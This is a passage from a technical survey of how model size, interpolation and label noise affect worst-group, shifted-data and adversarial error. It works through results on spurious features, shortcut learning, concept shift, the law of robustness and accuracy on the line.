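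$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta},$$

where $\pi$ is the rarer class's share and $\delta$ is the number of parameters per example. The usual weight is the first term alone. If the rarer class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per parameter, the usual weight is 4 and the formula gives 7.

In that case, if the class means lie two noise standard deviations from their midpoint, the formula's weight gives an error of 5.5% in each class, while subsampling gives 9.1%. Below the threshold, subsampling does worse because it discards data. But the correction grows as $\delta$ approaches $2\pi$, and beyond that point no weight can equalise the two error rates. If the rarer class makes up 20% of the data, this happens at 2.5 examples per parameter, well before the model can fit the data exactly. Stromberg and colleagues found the same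 tendency in photographs, where retraining on fewer examples required a larger weight.

### Model size without upweighting

The rise in worst-group error with model size depends on upweighting, because upweighting reduces that error in small models. Without upweighting, Sagawa and colleagues found worst-group error above 50% at every width on CelebA and about 44% at every size on Waterbirds. Average error still fell with size, to 4.6% on CelebA and 4.2% on Waterbirds.

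The linear example behaves the same way. When trained without weights, the best classifier that uses only the core and spurious features misclassifies 68% of the minority, compared with 78% for the large model. Relying on the spurious feature lowers the ID error, so using a small model does not prevent high minority error if it is trained without weights.

In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) looked at ordinary training across more architectures, varying depth and width. Larger models did not have clearly higher worst-group error in any of their settings. Pretrained models improved with size on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. On Waterbirds, going from an 18-layer to a 152-layer pretrained ResNet cut worst-group error by about 18%. Size made little difference on CelebA, or for models trained from scratch.

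The contrast between pretrained and untrained models suggests that the gains come from what larger models learn in pretraining. Pham and colleagues also trained their models until they fitted the training data almost perfectly, so most of their comparisons are between models past the threshold. The rise that Sagawa and colleagues found, by contrast, occurs as models approach an exact fit. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports similarly mixed results for fine-tuned models. Overparameterisation can harm worst-group accuracy, but larger models generally do better with both suitable pretraining and class balancing.

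Theory gives one reason why wide models pick up spurious features even without upweighting. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) considered labels that depend only on core features, which are correlated with spurious ones. With more examples than input dimensions, unpenalised linear regression gives the spurious features no weight on average. A ridge penalty changes this because the penalty is smaller when a coefficient is spread over two correlated features than when it is all on one.

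Suppose the core and spurious features each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the true coefficients are 1 and 0. With plenty of data and a penalty of 0.1, ridge regression estimates them as 0.73 and 0.23. The excess error is 0.015 while the correlation holds and rises to 0.13 if the features become independent.

Nonlinear random features act like a ridge penalty, as in the covariate-shift results. Bombari and Mondelli prove that a very wide random-feature model without a penalty makes almost the same predictions as linear regression with a ridge penalty. In their simulations, the model relied on the spurious features when its activation function was clearly nonlinear, but hardly at all when it was nearly linear. This comparison is between a wide model and plain linear regression, so it doesn't show that reliance keeps growing with width.

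They also prove that, given enough data, the penalty that minimises ID error lies in a range where increasing the penalty makes the model rely more on the spurious features. Tuning the penalty on ID test data therefore lowers ID error but leaves the model with some reliance on those features.

### Shortcuts that gradient descent learns first

A network can rely on a spurious feature without memorising anything. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves this for a two-layer ReLU network that sees new examples at every step of stochastic gradient descent. There is no fixed training set to memorise, so the preference for memorising fewer examples can't explain why the network relies on the spurious feature.

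Each input consists of $d$ values of $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $+1$ if the first two values differ and $-1$ if they are equal, a rule known as XOR. Neither value alone predicts the label. The third value, the shortcut, equals the label in all but a small minority of examples. The theorem covers training for about as long as the network would need to learn XOR if there were no shortcut. At the end, accuracy is close to 100% on the majority and close to zero on the minority.

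The network relies on the shortcut because it learns it sooner than XOR. A single informative value produces a strong gradient from the start, whereas the initial gradient towards XOR is about $\sqrt d$ times weaker. Both features then grow exponentially, but the shortcut soon classifies the majority with large margins. Such examples contribute almost nothing to the gradient of the logistic loss, so little gradient remains for learning XOR.

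The theorem covers widths from about $\log^5 d$ to any fixed power of $d$, and the effect does not depend on model size within that range. The shortcut also came to dominate in simulations with 100 inputs and only ten hidden units, well below that range. The theorem is therefore evidence that extra parameters do not cause every case of reliance on a spurious feature.

The result requires the minority's share to shrink faster than $1/\log d$ as the input length $d$ grows. In simulations with a larger, fixed share, the networks eventually learned XOR and classified both groups correctly. Some hidden units learned to detect XOR while others kept the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar also give a formula for when XOR overtakes the shortcut in an idealised network with one hidden unit. If the XOR signal starts at a size of 0.01, this takes almost five times as long with a minority of 1% as with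 one of 10%. Training time can therefore matter more here than the number of parameters.

### When the target itself changes

When the training data contain a spurious correlation, a model could in principle still learn a rule from the core feature that works in every group, but under concept shift the old rule becomes wrong. Suppose the old and new rules for flats with rents above £1,500 disagree on 20% of flats. A model that is wrong on 3% of flats under the old rule must be wrong on between 17% and 23% under the new one, because each flat has only two possible labels. A model with no errors under the old rule would be wrong on 20% of flats under the new one.

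The same reasoning applies to squared error. Let $f$ be the old target, $f_*$ the new one and $h$ the model, and suppose that the inputs keep their distribution. By the triangle inequality,

$$\left|\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(h-f_*)^2]} - \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(f-f_*)^2]}\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(h-f)^2]} .$$

The right-hand side is the square root of the excess ID error. As the excess ID error falls to zero, the excess OOD error approaches $\mathbb{E}[(f-f_*)^2]$. This is the general version of the error from changed coefficients in linear regression, which extra features could not reduce. If the targets differ by 0.36 on this measure, an excess ID error of 0.01 puts the excess OOD error between 0.25 and 0.49, and an excess ID error of zero makes it exactly 0.36. For its excess OOD error to be below 0.36, a model must make errors on the old data that happen to move it towards the new target.

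A model with little data may do this by accident, so more data can raise OOD error. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2024) derived this result for ridge regression in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*. They chose the penalty that minimises ID error, which removes the double-descent peak and makes ID error fall steadily as data are added.

Suppose all features are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the true coefficients change from $\beta$ in training to $\beta_*$ in use. With no data, ridge regression predicts zero for every input, and its excess OOD error is $\|\beta_*\|^2$. With unlimited data it learns $\beta$ exactly, and the error is $\|\beta-\beta_*\|^2$. The error moves steadily from one value to the other as data are added, so more data help only if

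$$\beta\cdot\beta_* > \tfrac12\|\beta\|^2 .$$

With $\|\beta\|=1$, more data lowers the error from 0.49 to 0.09 if all coefficients shrink to 70% of their old values, but raises it from 0.16 to 0.36 if they shrink to 40%. If the coefficient vector keeps its length but changes direction, more data raises the error once the angle between the old and new vectors exceeds 60 degrees. The amount of label noise affects how quickly the error changes but not whether it rises or falls.

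When the features have unequal variances, the model learns the high-variance ones first, so the OOD error can change direction as data are added. If only the coefficients of low-variance features change under the shift, the error can fall and then rise as the model learns relations that no longer hold. If the coefficients of high-variance features change, the error can rise and then fall.

Nguyen and colleagues found the same behaviour in small transformers trained on about a million linear regression tasks. Each transformer received example input-label pairs and predicted the label of a final input. When the input-label relation changed for that final input, extra examples lowered the error if the change was weak and raised it if the change was strong, closely matching the ridge formula. They also trained classifiers on photographs of digits and clothing, then shuffled the low-variance components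 among the test images. When few components remained intact, classifiers trained on more data were less accurate.

These experiments vary the amount of data but not the model's size. For the minimum-norm interpolator, the earlier formulas of Hastie and colleagues allow a rough comparison across the threshold. The table uses the same case as before, with true coefficients of squared length 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, and assumes that these coefficients shrink to 40% of their original values after training.

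| Features per example | Excess ID error | Excess OOD error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| 1.1 | 2.59 | 2.84 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.21 |

The double-descent peak remains after the shift, but away from the peak the ranking of the models reverses. The fit with ten features per example has the lowest OOD error because it has learned so little of the old relation. Even this fit does worse than always predicting zero, which has an excess OOD error of 0.16.

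## Small worst-case input changes

The adversarial error is the expected loss when an adversary who knows the model moves each input by up to a small distance $\varepsilon$ to maximise the loss, without changing its label. For a classifier, it is the share of inputs that have a misclassified point within $\varepsilon$. It is never below the ID error, because the adversary can leave an input unchanged.

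### The length of the coefficient vector

In a linear model, moving an input by $\delta$ changes the prediction by $\delta^\top\hat\beta$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most $\|\delta\|\,\|\hat\beta\|$, and it reaches that size when $\delta$ points along $\hat\beta$. An adversary with budget $\varepsilon$ can therefore push any prediction up or down by $\varepsilon\|\hat\beta\|$. If the prediction is already off by $x^\top e$, where $e = \hat\beta-\beta$, the adversary pushes it further the same way, and the excess squared error becomes

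$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(|x^\top e| + \varepsilon\|\hat\beta\|\big)^2\Big].$$

The ordinary excess error $e^\top\Sigma e$ gives little weight to directions in which the inputs barely vary, but the norm weights all directions equally. Noise in those low-variance directions can therefore add little to ordinary test error and still make the model very sensitive to small worst-case input changes.

The earlier example of benign overfitting has 10,000 training points, ten strong directions of variance 1 and a million weak ones of variance 0.0001. Fitting the noise gives each weak coefficient a variance of about $0.0001\sigma^2$. Together these coefficients add only $0.01\sigma^2$ to the ID error but $100\sigma^2$ to the squared norm of the coefficients. The inputs have a length of about 10.5, and moving one by 0.1 in the worst direction adds about $\sigma^2$ to the error, as much as the label noise.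 Moving it the same distance in a random direction adds about a millionth of that.

### Benign overfitting under attack

*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) proves that when the minimum-norm interpolator overfits benignly and the label noise does not fade too quickly, its adversarial error grows without bound as $n$ grows, for any fixed perturbation budget, even though its excess ID error tends to zero. Up to a constant, fitting the noise adds at least $n\sigma^2/T$ to the squared norm, where $T$ is the total variance of the weak directions. Benign overfitting requires $T$ to be small compared with $n$, so this term grows with $n$ unless the noise fades too quickly. The paper proves the same result for very wide two-layer ReLU networks in the lazy-training regime.

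This cannot happen without label noise, because the minimum-norm interpolator is then a projection of the true coefficient vector and so cannot be longer than that vector.

The table shows what extra parameters and a ridge penalty do in the example, using the same rough calculation.

| Fit | Noise in ID error | Noise in squared norm | Shrinkage of signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million weak directions | $0.011\sigma^2$ | $100\sigma^2$ | 1% |
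| Ten million, same total variance | $0.002\sigma^2$ | $100\sigma^2$ | 1% |
| Ten million, same variance each | $0.002\sigma^2$ | $10\sigma^2$ | 9% |
| One million, ridge penalty of 0.1 | $0.001\sigma^2$ | $0.8\sigma^2$ | 10% |

Spreading the same variance over more directions lowers the in-distribution error but doesn't change the sensitivity. Extra directions reduce the sensitivity only if they increase the total variance, and in that case they also shrink the signal.

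The ridge penalty works much better here. If the noise variance and the squared length of the true coefficients are both 1, the excess ID error is about 0.011 with or without the penalty. But Hao and Zhang prove that ridge regression doesn't always work this well. If the input variances and the true coefficients both fall off slowly enough, for any penalty either the adversarial error diverges or the ID error becomes many times larger than the interpolator's, though it may still tend to zero more slowly. They acknowledge that when either falls off quickly, as in this example, a model restricted to the leading directions can do well on both errors.

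### Any classifier that fits wrong labels

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved a result for classifiers of every kind. Suppose the data fall into $k$ equally likely balls of radius $\rho$, each containing a single class, and a fraction $\eta$ of the training labels is flipped. With at least

$$\frac{k}{\eta}\log\frac{k}{\delta}$$

training examples, every ball contains a mislabelled one with probability at least $1-\delta$. Any new input is then within $2\rho$ of a mislabelled example, and a classifier that fits that example is wrong there. The adversarial error is therefore 100%, even if the classifier is right everywhere except at the mislabelled points and so has an ID error of zero. With 100 balls and 1% of labels flipped, 76,000 examples are enough for 95% confidence.

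In one experiment, Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST. Ordinary training fitted every label. Adversarial training, which trains on worst-case versions of the images, left 997 examples misclassified, and 994 of them had random labels. Even this network fitted most of the random labels, since 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images is 9,000. Sanyal and colleagues also found that removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) strengthens the theorem and reports that naturally occurring label errors do less harm than uniformly random ones.

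*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) derives the lowest adversarial error that any interpolator can guarantee when the target is smooth, the labels are noisy and the inputs are spread over a $d$-dimensional cube. When $n\varepsilon^d$ is small, fitting the data exactly adds a term of that order to the error of the best method of any kind. This term is roughly the chance that a new input has a training example within the adversary's reach, where the adversary can exploit the fitted noise. Once $n\varepsilon^d$ reaches about 1, the interpolator's error no longer tends to zero, and more data can make it worse.

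One simulation used 80 noisy training points on an interval of length 4. An attacker who could shift an input by up to 0.05 could move about 86% of new inputs onto a training point. The error of an ordinary local polynomial fit rose from 0.072 without an attack to 0.158 with one. For an interpolating version that is provably near-optimal without attacks, the error rose from 0.093 to 0.827.

Peng and Yang conclude that no change of architecture can make an interpolating network optimally robust. In high dimensions, though, the extra term is tiny unless the budget is very large. With 60,000 examples and ignoring constants, $n\varepsilon^d$ reaches 1 at $\varepsilon = 0.33$ in ten dimensions, but in 784 dimensions it does not reach 1 until $\varepsilon = 0.986$. The theorem therefore has little bearing on small changes to raw pixels, unless images behave as if they had far fewer dimensions.

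### Exact fits to clean labels

Interpolation can raise adversarial error even when the labels contain no noise. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, studied this in linear regression with uncorrelated features of equal variance. They let the adversary move inputs only at right angles to the true coefficient vector, so the correct answer never changes.

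The minimum-norm fit here underestimates the coefficients along the true direction and adds spurious coefficients at right angles to it. The two flaws are weighted equally in ordinary error, but the adversary can exploit only the spurious coefficients. A ridge penalty shrinks the spurious coefficients but worsens the underestimation. This tradeoff can be worthwhile under attack even though it raises the ordinary error.

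With a budget of 0.4 and true coefficients of length 1, their formula gives the interpolator an adversarial error of 0.77 with two features per example and 1.02 with four. The second is worse than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. The best ridge penalties lower the interpolator's errors to 0.75 and 0.96. These gains are modest, but the best penalty rises from about 0.2 to about 3, so the larger model needs more regularisation. By contrast, much of the work on ordinary error had suggested that regularisation becomes redundant in very large models.

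Donhauser and colleagues found the same effect in logistic regression, and early stopping had a similar benefit in small neural networks trained on cleaned images of digits. They also show that, in their setting, a low adversarial error guarantees a low error under any shift that moves the mean of the inputs by no more than the budget, provided the move is again at right angles to the true coefficients.

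### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

These results make exact fits look dangerous, but there is also a theorem that models need many parameters to be robust. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered the Lipschitz constant of a fitted function $f$, the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that caused it. For a linear model this is the coefficient norm. They prove that, with high probability, any exact fit to $n$ noisy labels by a model with $p$ parameters satisfies

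$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sigma\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the input dimension and the inputs have a length of about 1. About $n$ parameters are enough to fit the data, but a smooth fit needs about $nd$.

The proof is a counting argument. In high dimensions, a function with a small Lipschitz constant $L$ is nearly constant over most inputs, so the probability that it matches $n$ random labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent about $e^p$ distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to match only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. The proof assumes that smooth functions are nearly constant over most inputs, as they are when inputs are normally distributed, and that the parameters are of moderate size and affect the function smoothly. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes these assumptions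 one at a time. Its bound for general bounded inputs is different, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) gives the order of that bound as $n^{1/d}$. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) recovers the original bound for some inputs with heavier tails.

The theorem does not guarantee that a smooth fit will predict well on new inputs. For random inputs on a high-dimensional sphere, Bubeck and Sellke show that $n(d+1)$ parameters are enough to fit all the labels smoothly. Their function stores every training example and places a smooth bump of the right height on each, so it predicts zero for nearly every new input.

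They also made what they call a highly speculative comparison with practice. If MNIST behaves as if it had 15 to 150 dimensions, a smooth fit needs one to ten million parameters. In earlier experiments with adversarial training, robust accuracy had jumped from 10% to 90% at about 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than robustly trained networks had at the time.

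A classifier's output jumps from one label to another, so its Lipschitz constant is not a useful measure. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the model classifies differently. Under similar assumptions, it proves that a classifier whose training error is well below the best ID error in its model class has a class stability of at most about $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$ in high dimensions. With $p\approx n$ and $d=784$ pixels, this bound is about 0.04, ignoring constants. High stability again requires about $nd$ parameters.

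Von Berg and colleagues trained networks of increasing width to at least 99% training accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and stability rose with width before levelling off. But this stability measure does not depend on whether predictions are correct, and the fully connected networks classified only about half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They also note that their theorems do not bound out-of-distribution error.

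### Why many parameters are not enough

Bubeck and Sellke's bound limits how robust a model of a given size can be, but a particular model may be far less robust than the bound allows. In a linear model $p = d$, so the bound is $\sigma\sqrt n$ at any size. Adding features adds as many input dimensions as parameters, so the model never has the surplus of parameters that a smooth fit requires. The benign overfitting example is consistent with this bound, since its coefficient norm is about $10\sigma$, or $105\sigma$ after rescaling the inputs to length 1, and $\sigma\sqrt n$ is $100\sigma$.

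Even a model with the surplus may be sensitive to small input changes. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, measure sensitivity as the size of the model's gradient at a new input times the length of that input. They prove that for random-feature models with common activation functions, when $n$ is well below $d^{3/2}$, this sensitivity grows at least as fast as $n^{1/6}$, however many features the model has. A plausible reason that more features don't prevent this growth is that a very wide random-feature model approaches a fixed kernel machine, so further features hardly change the fitted function.

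Bombari and colleagues prove a different result for networks whose first layer is also trained, in the lazy regime. If the activation function is even, meaning that it has the same value at $u$ and $-u$, the sensitivity is of order $\sqrt{nd/p}$, up to logarithmic factors. Such a network becomes robust once it has about $nd$ parameters, the minimum necessary, whereas that number is not sufficient for random features.

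Experiments have disagreed about how network size affects robustness to these changes. In *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) suspected that some attacks had failed to find the damaging changes. They repeated the comparison with a stronger set of attacks and a tool that detects such failures, and found overparameterised networks more robust than underparameterised ones. In the deep double-descent experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues, error on adversarially altered images also peaked and then fell as networks grew.

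This is compatible with the harm from interpolation, because Gupta and colleagues compared large networks with small ones, while Donhauser and colleagues compared an exact fit with a regularised fit of the same size. In the equal-variance table from the section on the peak, the squared coefficient norm falls from 3.41 at $g = 1.1$ to 0.13 at $g = 10$, so a model far past the threshold is less sensitive than one close to it. A ridge penalty would still make either less sensitive.

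### Contaminated training data

Large errors can also occur in the training data while the test data stays clean. *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data* (Werner, 2026) simulated this for linear regression with 50 training examples and up to 5,000 features, 20 of which affect the label. Some simulations added 100 to the labels of between 10% and 50% of the training examples. Others added 100 to a tenth of the feature values in the same share of examples.

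Contaminated features made little difference to the minimum-norm interpolator. With contaminated labels, the first descent disappeared, and test error rose from the smallest model to the peak at 50 features. It then fell, and at 5,000 features it was comparable to the error after training on clean data. At that size the interpolator also did better than several methods designed to resist outliers. Werner calls this robustness surprising.

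When the features are independent, the earlier formulas suggest that the 5,000-feature model resists the outliers because it learns almost nothing from any label, including the correct ones. Adding 100 to a tenth of the labels acts like noise with a variance of 1,000. If the true coefficients have a squared length of 20, as they do on average in one version of the simulation, the excess error is about 690 with exactly the right 20 features and about 30 with 5,000. Always predicting zero gives an excess error of 20, which is lower than both.

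The second descent also depended on the features having a mean of zero. When Werner set the mean to 5, the error after training on contaminated labels fell from its peak only to about the small models' level.

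## Test accuracy as a predictor of accuracy on shifted data

Most of the theorems so far describe how one kind of shift affects a model. Instead, experimenters have often measured many trained models on both familiar and shifted data and looked for a relation between the two accuracies. Between 2019 and 2021 they repeatedly found a nearly linear relation, a pattern now known as accuracy on the line. Later work found exceptions, and some arise when models fit noisy labels exactly, which is also when double descent is most pronounced.

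### The straight lines of 2019 to 2021

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether years of tuning on the same test images had inflated reported accuracies. They built two new test sets, CIFAR-10.1 (2,000 images) and ImageNetV2 (10,000 images), by repeating the original CIFAR-10 and ImageNet procedures as closely as they could, using the same image sources and labelling instructions. Every model was less accurate on the new sets, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and roughly 10 to 14 on ImageNetV2.

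But the models kept almost the same order, and their new accuracies lay close to a straight line. In terms of error, the two lines are

$$R_Q \approx 0.037 + 1.69\,R_P \ \text{ (CIFAR-10)}, \qquad R_Q \approx 0.092 + 1.11\,R_P \ \text{ (ImageNet)}.$$

Each percentage point gained on the original CIFAR-10 test set corresponded to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new one. This is evidence against the explanation that researchers had merely fitted their models to the original test images, because the newest models should then have gained little on new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. On ImageNet, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest of their candidate images.

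Both senses of stability improve along the CIFAR-10 line. As ID error falls from 10% to 5%, OOD error falls from 20.6% to 12.2%, so the gap shrinks from 10.6 points to 7.2. On ImageNet the gap hardly changed. AlexNet, from 2012, lost 12.5 points on the new images, and the best model of 2018 still lost 10.7.

In 2020 Taori and colleagues extended the comparison to 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. For each of four new collections of photographs and video frames, they fitted a line to the results of the 78 models with ordinary training. The $r^2$ values ranged from 0.83 to 1.00, where 1 means that ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy perfectly.

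They then used the line as a baseline, defining a model's effective robustness as its accuracy on the shifted data minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its ID accuracy. This differs from both OOD error and the robustness gap. A model with an ID error of 10% and an OOD error of 14% does 6.6 points better than the CIFAR-10 line above predicts. A model with errors of 4% and 10% does only half a point better, although it makes fewer mistakes on both kinds of data.

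Few techniques produced much effective robustness. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and the best examples gained just one or two points. Effective robustness also does not guarantee higher accuracy on shifted data. In a test on neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks were on average 6.7 points more accurate on the shifted frames than their standard test accuracy predicted, but adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the ordinary version.

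In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to transformers. They plotted accuracy on shifted data against test accuracy, using the probit scale for both. This scale replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The points fell closer to a straight line on this scale. The table gives some of the fits.

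| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another new test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet pictures of the same classes | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
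| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

For CIFAR-10 models tested on CIFAR-10.2, changing a model's size, regularisation, training time or number of training examples moved the model along the line relating accuracy on the two data sets, not off it. The same was true of four other pairs of data sets.

Even in 2021 there were exceptions. On Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images for tumour detection, models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on images from a new hospital. Adding random pixel noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the relation, to an $R^2$ of 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the images, $R^2$ rose to 0.93.

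### How a line can arise, and why it is not a guarantee

Miller and colleagues offer a simple case in which the line is provable. Suppose there are two equally common classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and the inputs of class $y$ are normally distributed around $y\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. A linear classifier with coefficients $\theta$ then has an accuracy of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\right).$$

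The shift changes $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and the standard deviation to $\gamma\sigma$. The accuracy becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha\,\theta^\top\mu + \beta\,\theta^\top\Delta}{\gamma\sigma\|\theta\|}\right).$$

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any $\theta$ chosen without knowledge of that direction, so the term with $\Delta$ nearly disappears. On the probit scale, the new accuracy is then $\alpha/\gamma$ times the old one. This ratio doesn't depend on $\theta$, so all linear classifiers lie on the same line, whatever their training method.

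If $\alpha/\gamma = 0.7$, an ID accuracy of 80% falls to 72% after the shift, 95% falls to 87.5% and 99% falls to 94.8%. ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy almost perfectly here, but such a close fit means only that the loss of accuracy is predictable. The error of the most accurate model still rises from 1% to more than 5%.

The proof fails if someone chooses $\Delta$ after seeing the models, as an adversary would. It also fails if the shift changes the shape of the covariance, which may explain the result with pixel noise. Tripuraneni and colleagues proved a linear relation under changes in covariance, but for random-feature models that differ only in width. The models in these experiments differ in many other ways.

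Older theory bounds the difference between a model's ID and OOD accuracy by some measure of distance between the two distributions. The bound covers every model, including ones that nobody has trained yet, but it allows any OOD accuracy within that distance of the ID accuracy. The line is far more precise, but it only summarises tested models, and a model trained differently may lie elsewhere. For example, networks trained on ImageNet that classified CIFAR-10 images without training on CIFAR-10 followed a separate line, closer to equal accuracy on the old and new test sets.

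A high $R^2$ is also little help in choosing between two similar models. Suppose OOD accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points across the models in a plot. An $R^2$ of 0.99 then leaves typical deviations of 1 point from the line, and an $R^2$ of 0.88 leaves about 3.5 points. Deviations of this size can easily reverse the order of two models whose ID accuracies differ by half a point. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues trained with different seeds had nearly equal ID accuracies, so a line fitted to many architectures couldn't have predicted which copy would be most accurate on corrupted images.

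### Inverse relations and label noise

In the earlier cow-and-camel example, the classifier that uses the background has the lower ID error but does far worse when the backgrounds no longer match the animals. For some time it was unclear whether such inverse relations occurred outside constructed examples. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found them in several real data sets. As ID accuracy rose in these data sets, accuracy on shifted data improved by less and less, and eventually fell.

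Teney and colleagues also criticise the common recommendation to select the model with the best ID accuracy and test only that one on shifted data. Where the relation between the two accuracies is inverse, researchers who follow this recommendation discard the best models for the shifted data before testing them, and so can't discover the inverse relation.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that the slope can reverse when the model interpolates wrong labels and the inputs also contain many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the label. As in the earlier accounts of fitted noise, the model memorises the wrong labels through these features, and their coefficients grow.

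If $k$ nuisance coefficients each have size $\tau$, a shift that moves each of those features by $\gamma$ in the harmful direction lowers the classifier's score by $k\tau\gamma$. Any example with a positive score below that amount changes class. With coefficients of size 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.25$, the score falls by 1 if there are 40 of them and by 2.5 if there are 100. A larger training set helps the model learn the relevant feature, but it also contains more wrong labels, and memorising them adds nuisance coefficients. In simulations with one relevant feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% wrong labels, larger training sets raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, whereas both rose when there were no wrong labels.

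These simulations use a very unfavourable shift. For each trained model, Sanyal and colleagues moved every nuisance feature against the sign of its coefficient, which is the adversarial choice of $\Delta$ that the proof of the line excludes. When they turned the shift away from this worst direction, the inverse relation held up to an angle of about 45 degrees, then became positive as the angle approached 90. A random direction in 300 dimensions is usually within a few degrees of perpendicular to the worst one. The simulations therefore show that a reversal is possible, but they don't suggest that an arbitrary shift would cause one.

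The image experiments are better evidence, because their shift did not depend on the model. In one, networks learned to tell low digits from high ones in coloured MNIST images, where colour was linked to the label more strongly in training than in the shifted test. In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were.

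The other experiment used about 400 networks trained on satellite images. In 90% of the training images, the type of site matched the region of the world in a fixed pattern, and each label had a 50% chance of being noisy. Among networks that fitted all the noisy labels, those with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. Among networks that did not fit them all, because of early stopping, stronger regularisation or a smaller width, the relation was positive, though weaker than with clean labels. Clean labels gave a positive relation even with the spurious correlation between site type and region, and noisy labels without that correlation gave almost no relation. So in these data the reversal required both the spurious correlation and an exact fit to the noise. A noise level of 50% is probably far higher than in most real data sets.

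### What the benchmarks leave out

*Accuracy on the Line* covered shifts such as new cameras, later years and new collections of photographs. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many of the standard test sets contain no harmful change in a spurious correlation. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading data sets they audited still showed this pattern. They recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break old correlations.

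In the cow-and-camel example, photographs from another country might have different light and breeds but still show 95% of the animals on their usual background. The classifier that relies on the background could then still score higher, and the test would not reveal its weakness. A line on such a benchmark is therefore not good evidence that models have avoided spurious features, though it still holds for the shifts that the benchmark contains. If the shortcuts keep working wherever people use a model, ID accuracy remains a useful guide there.

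A second group argues that benchmarks do contain harmful shifts, but that averaging hides them. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained between 710 and 4,200 models per task and recorded which shifted examples each model classified correctly. Their method, OODSelect, searches for a subset of these examples, of a given size, on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with ID accuracy. It gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, with a penalty that keeps their sum at the chosen size.

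The table shows the largest subsets they report with a correlation of about $-0.3$ or lower.

| Task | Shifted examples | Reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, any abnormality | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumours in tissue, one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Everyday objects from another collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
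| Tumours in tissue, another new hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife at a new camera site | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

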